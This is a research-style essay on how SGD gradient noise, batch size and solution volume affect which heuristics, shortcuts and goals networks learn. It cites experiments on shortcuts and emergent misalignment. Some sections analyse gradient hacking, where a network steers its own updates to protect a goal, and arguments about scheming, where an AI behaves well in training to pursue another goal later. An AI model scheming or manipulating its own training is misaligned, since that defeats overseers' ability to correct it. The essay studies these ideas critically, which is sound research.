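With batches of one example, the threshold is 0.05. The weights halve about every 170 steps, and the neuron never learns the heuristic. With batches of 64, the threshold is about 0.0008. The weights double about every 750 steps while they are small, and the neuron learns the heuristic with an average strength of about 0.009. Momentum of 0.9 raises this second threshold tenfold, to 0.0078, just below the signal. A change in batch size can thus determine whether a network uses a heuristic.

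In this model, noise removes weak heuristics but not strong ones that rarely apply. Suppose a cue appears in only 1% of examples but changes the answer by 1 whenever it appears. Its rarity reduces both the average push from the signal and the effect of the noise by a factor of 100, so it doesn't change whether the signal exceeds the threshold. The signal is 1, far above 0.05, and the neuron learns the rule even with batches of one, though about 100 times more slowly than if the cue were always present. A rule that matters in one level out of a thousand is therefore more likely to go unlearned because training ends too early than because noise suppresses it.

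### Modular networks and equalised gradients

Wentworth suspected that SGD's drift toward low noise favours modular networks, whose separate parts mirror separate parts of the environment. The intuition is that training tends to keep parts that help consistently and lose those that help only sometimes.

The identity task of Arditi and colleagues is a simple test of the conjecture that low gradient noise favours modularity. When the label noise is even, rotating the hidden layer doesn't change the gradient noise, so a modular network, in which each hidden unit carries one input, has the same gradient noise as a network in which each unit carries a mixture. With two inputs, this is true even if only one is active in each example. Low noise therefore doesn't favour modularity in linear networks. An activation function such as ReLU breaks the rotation symmetry, so the conjecture could still hold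 in other networks. The collapse that Chen and colleagues studied is a different effect, because it shrinks a network without necessarily dividing it into modules.

A comment on Wentworth's post discusses gradient hacking, the idea that a network could influence its own training updates, for instance to protect a goal. The commenter imagined a strong form in which a network makes its gradient nearly the same on every example. The variance of the gradient would then be close to zero, so the drift toward low noise would favour such a network.

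This inference has a gap, because equal gradients protect a weight only if they are all zero. If the gradients on two examples are 1 and 3 and the network equalises them to 2 and 2, the noise disappears, but the average gradient is still 2, so SGD keeps changing the weight at the same average speed. Gradients can all be zero without any hacking, as in a silent neuron or a network that fits every example exactly. The comment also assumes that a network could control its gradients in this way, and a preference for low noise doesn't make that more feasible. At most, the drift would help such a network persist if it already existed and had nearly reached a minimum.

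### The rival account: solution volume

The volume hypothesis offers a different explanation of what networks learn, one that doesn't depend on gradient noise. It holds that most weight settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. Training would then tend to find a good solution for the same reason that picking one of these settings at random would.

Small differences in a minimum's width, multiplied across many weights, produce enormous differences in its volume. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that a minimum twice as wide along each of N weights has 2^N times the volume, or about 10³⁰ times for 100 weights. The paper also reports that minima that do very badly on new data, found by training on deliberately wrong labels, occupy much smaller volumes than ordinary ones.

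The direct tests gave conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) compares two earlier ones. Peleg and Hein drew random weights until a network fitted all its training examples, and the resulting networks did worse on new data than networks trained by SGD. Yang and colleagues estimated volumes with a method from molecular simulation and found that typical solutions usually did about as well as SGD's or better. They used many more training examples than Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32, so the amount of data might explain the conflict.

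To test this, Pakman and colleagues used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1, so they could measure volume by counting weight settings. They trained on 30, 300 or 600 images of digits or clothing. Counting every setting is impossible, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time. The walk keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy, and it avoids combinations it has already visited often. Once it visits all the combinations about equally, the estimates give their relative sizes. The advantage of gradient training over a random solution generally shrank as the training set grew.

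This supports the volume account for larger datasets, but 600 images is still very few. It also doesn't isolate noise, because the advantage on small datasets could come from following the gradient, with or without noise. Architecture also affects whether the volume hypothesis holds. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves for matrix factorisation, a simple model of a neural network, that the hypothesis fails when the network is wide compared with its depth and holds when it is deep compared with its width.

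The two accounts can be combined. On a flat stretch of loss with equal noise in all directions, SGD at steady state spends time in each solution in proportion to the solution's volume divided by its diffusion coefficient. If one solution has 1,000 times the volume of another but four times the diffusion coefficient, SGD still spends 250 times as long there. Volume may therefore outweigh noise in a large network. Between separate wells, however, noise appears in an exponential, so it can also have a very large effect. Both calculations assume that SGD has time to reach a steady state. In one small model in *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, the Bayesian posterior, which takes volume into account, concentrated on a single point as the data increased, while SGD stayed spread along a line where the noise had vanished.

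A solution's volume doesn't determine whether a network learns the right goal either. Pakman and colleagues point out that how well a solution generalises depends on the new data as well as the training set. If the test levels keep the coin at the end, "go to the end" generalises well, whatever its volume.

### What training selects for in arguments about scheming

Corlouer and colleagues suggest that understanding SGD's bias may be important for AI safety. The bias matters most in arguments about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training because doing so serves a different goal it intends to pursue later. A schemer and an honest system could behave identically in training, so we can't tell them apart by training loss alone.

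A common argument holds that a schemer seems the more likely result of training because very many goals would give an AI a reason to behave well during training, while only a few goals are the intended ones. Critics object that the same counting would wrongly predict that large networks fail on new data, since most functions that fit a training set do. Turning the count into a probability requires knowing how much weight training gives each goal, which depends on the volume of parameter space that produces it, gradient noise and the path that training takes.

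A second argument, from *You Are What You Eat* (2025), is that human values involve many special cases and fine distinctions, so a bias toward simple solutions could make a model learn simpler, misaligned values even if the data specify the right ones exactly. The weak-heuristic calculation partly supports this concern. Noise can suppress distinctions that barely affect the answers, but it need not suppress a rare exception that affects them strongly.

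The same calculation applies to scheming. If a network already produces good behaviour directly, extra machinery for scheming contributes nothing to its training performance, so its signal is zero and noise or weight decay would tend to remove it. If scheming is what produces the good behaviour, it has a strong signal and will survive. The calculation doesn't favour either outcome, because it can't determine whether direct good behaviour or scheming develops first.

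### Do noisier runs rely less on shortcuts?

Shortcuts are easier to study than goals, because researchers can build a misleading cue into the training data and make it useless in the test. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) did this with several image datasets in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*. In Colored MNIST the shortcut is the colour of a handwritten digit, in Double MNIST it is a bright second digit next to a dim one, and in MNIST-CIFAR it is a digit attached to a photograph. The shortcut gave the wrong answer for only 2.5% of the training images in the first two datasets and 10% in the third, but in the test it was unrelated to the answer.

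Most of the networks were trained at a constant learning rate until they classified every training image correctly. The table gives their accuracy on the test, where relying on the shortcut no longer helps.

| Dataset | Network | Setting varied | Range | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | learning rate | 0.001 to 0.15 | 72.3% | 92.2% |
| Colored MNIST | ResNet-18 | batch size | 100 to 3 | 68.4% | 90.3% |
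| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | learning rate | 0.001 to 0.1 | 24.3% | 47.5% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | ResNet-18 | batch size | 100 to 3 | 26.0% | 46.2% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | learning rate | 0.001 to 0.25 | 88.1% | 96.4% |
| Double MNIST | ResNet-18 | batch size | 100 to 3 | 85.4% | 96.6% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | fully connected | learning rate | 0.001 to 0.01 | 35.2% | 35.4% |

(The paper lists the batch sizes as 0.01 to 0.33, which make sense only as reciprocals.) Higher learning rates generally reduced reliance on the shortcut, often by a lot, although the fully connected network's reliance hardly changed on MNIST-CIFAR.

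In the explanation that Barsbey and colleagues propose, networks learn the shortcut first, and a high learning rate then quickly makes their outputs more extreme. The networks become confidently wrong on the few images that contradict the shortcut, and the usual classification loss is high for confident mistakes. For example, suppose 2.5% of the images contradict the shortcut, and the network favours the shortcut's answer by a score of 2 on every image. The contradicting images then contribute 30% of the loss. If all the scores triple, they contribute 98%, so training concentrates on the images that the shortcut gets wrong. This mechanism needs large steps but not random batches, so it is not noise-induced drift.

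Two other results suggest an explanation other than slow drift. Penalising large weights raised accuracy on Colored MNIST to 89.7%, nearly as high as small batches did. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 dataset, using a high learning rate for only the first 1,000 steps gave nearly all of its benefit. Noise in the product model would take far longer, about 6,900 steps, to halve an imbalance between two weights with a learning rate of 0.1, batches of 100 and a gradient variance of 1.

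Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, tested batch noise more directly. Their network had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and colour matched the answer for 90% of the images. Training on the full data and training with batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy. After full-data training, the gradients of individual images still grouped mainly by colour, and accuracy on new images was 97.10%. After small-batch training, the gradients grouped by digit class, and accuracy on new images was 98.06%.

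The difference in accuracy is small, and colour was still a useful cue in that test, so the grouping of the gradients is the more relevant evidence. The full-data run may also have needed more steps, as full-data training did in Geiping's image classifier.

The theory behind the experiment treats each image as a player that supports either the digit or the colour. Random batches sometimes bring together many images that support the digit, which gives this strategy a chance to spread. But the stochastic equation for the share of images that support the digit has no noise-induced drift, because its noise has constant strength.

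Li and colleagues also found three neurons associated with the digit and a fourth associated with colour, which resembles the modularity that Wentworth expected. But they identified these neurons by retraining the last layer with a penalty that itself favours using few neurons, and they didn't compare the separation at different noise levels.

*ModelDiff* (2022) compared image classifiers trained with a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 256 to classifiers trained with a learning rate of 0.02 and a batch size of 1,024. The ratio of learning rate to batch size, which sets the strength of the noise, was 20 times higher in the first group. Adding a small rectangular patch to an image raised the predicted probability of "truck" by 2% in the noisier group and by 7% in the other. The groups clearly differed in how much they relied on this specific heuristic, but the comparison changed the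 learning rate and the batch size together.

Noise in the data can have a different effect. When Li and colleagues added random noise to the pixels, their network relied more on colour. Random changes to the labels may help limit memorisation. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a network that can learn either a signal shared by many examples or the irrelevant details of each one. Both grow exponentially at first, but label noise then keeps the memorised details within a fixed range while the shared signal continues to grow. However, a shortcut that appears in most of the training images is also a shared signal, so this result gives no reason to expect label noise to remove it.

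The choice of optimizer can also matter. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam is less biased toward simple solutions than SGD and does better on datasets with misleading cues. Its theory compares Adam with ordinary gradient descent, which has no batch noise, so a bias toward simple shortcuts can arise without that noise.

### A test closer to values

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, came closer to testing whether gradient noise affects a model's values. Emergent misalignment occurs when a language model fine-tuned on bad behaviour in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules. Some lowered the rate smoothly, while others raised and lowered it repeatedly. The aim was to find out whether any schedule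 led to a solution that fitted the advice equally well but caused less misalignment elsewhere.

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score. This difference shrank steadily as they used more test questions, as it would if it came mostly from chance. They therefore found no run that combined a lower loss with meaningfully better alignment, and training loss remained the main predictor of misalignment. This is evidence against a large effect of the schedule in one model on one dataset. It is weaker evidence about gradient noise, because the experiment had no full-data run and didn't vary the batch size separately.

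No known experiment links noise-induced drift to the goals that an AI system learns. The coin game would allow a direct test. Researchers could train many agents with different batch sizes, for the same number of steps and to the same reward, and then move the coin. If agents trained with larger batches, and so less noise, went to the end of the level more or less often than the others, researchers could train another group with little noise but add the deterministic penalty from the entropic loss. If this group behaved like the agents trained with more noise, that would suggest that the average push from noise, rather than its randomness, had influenced the goal.
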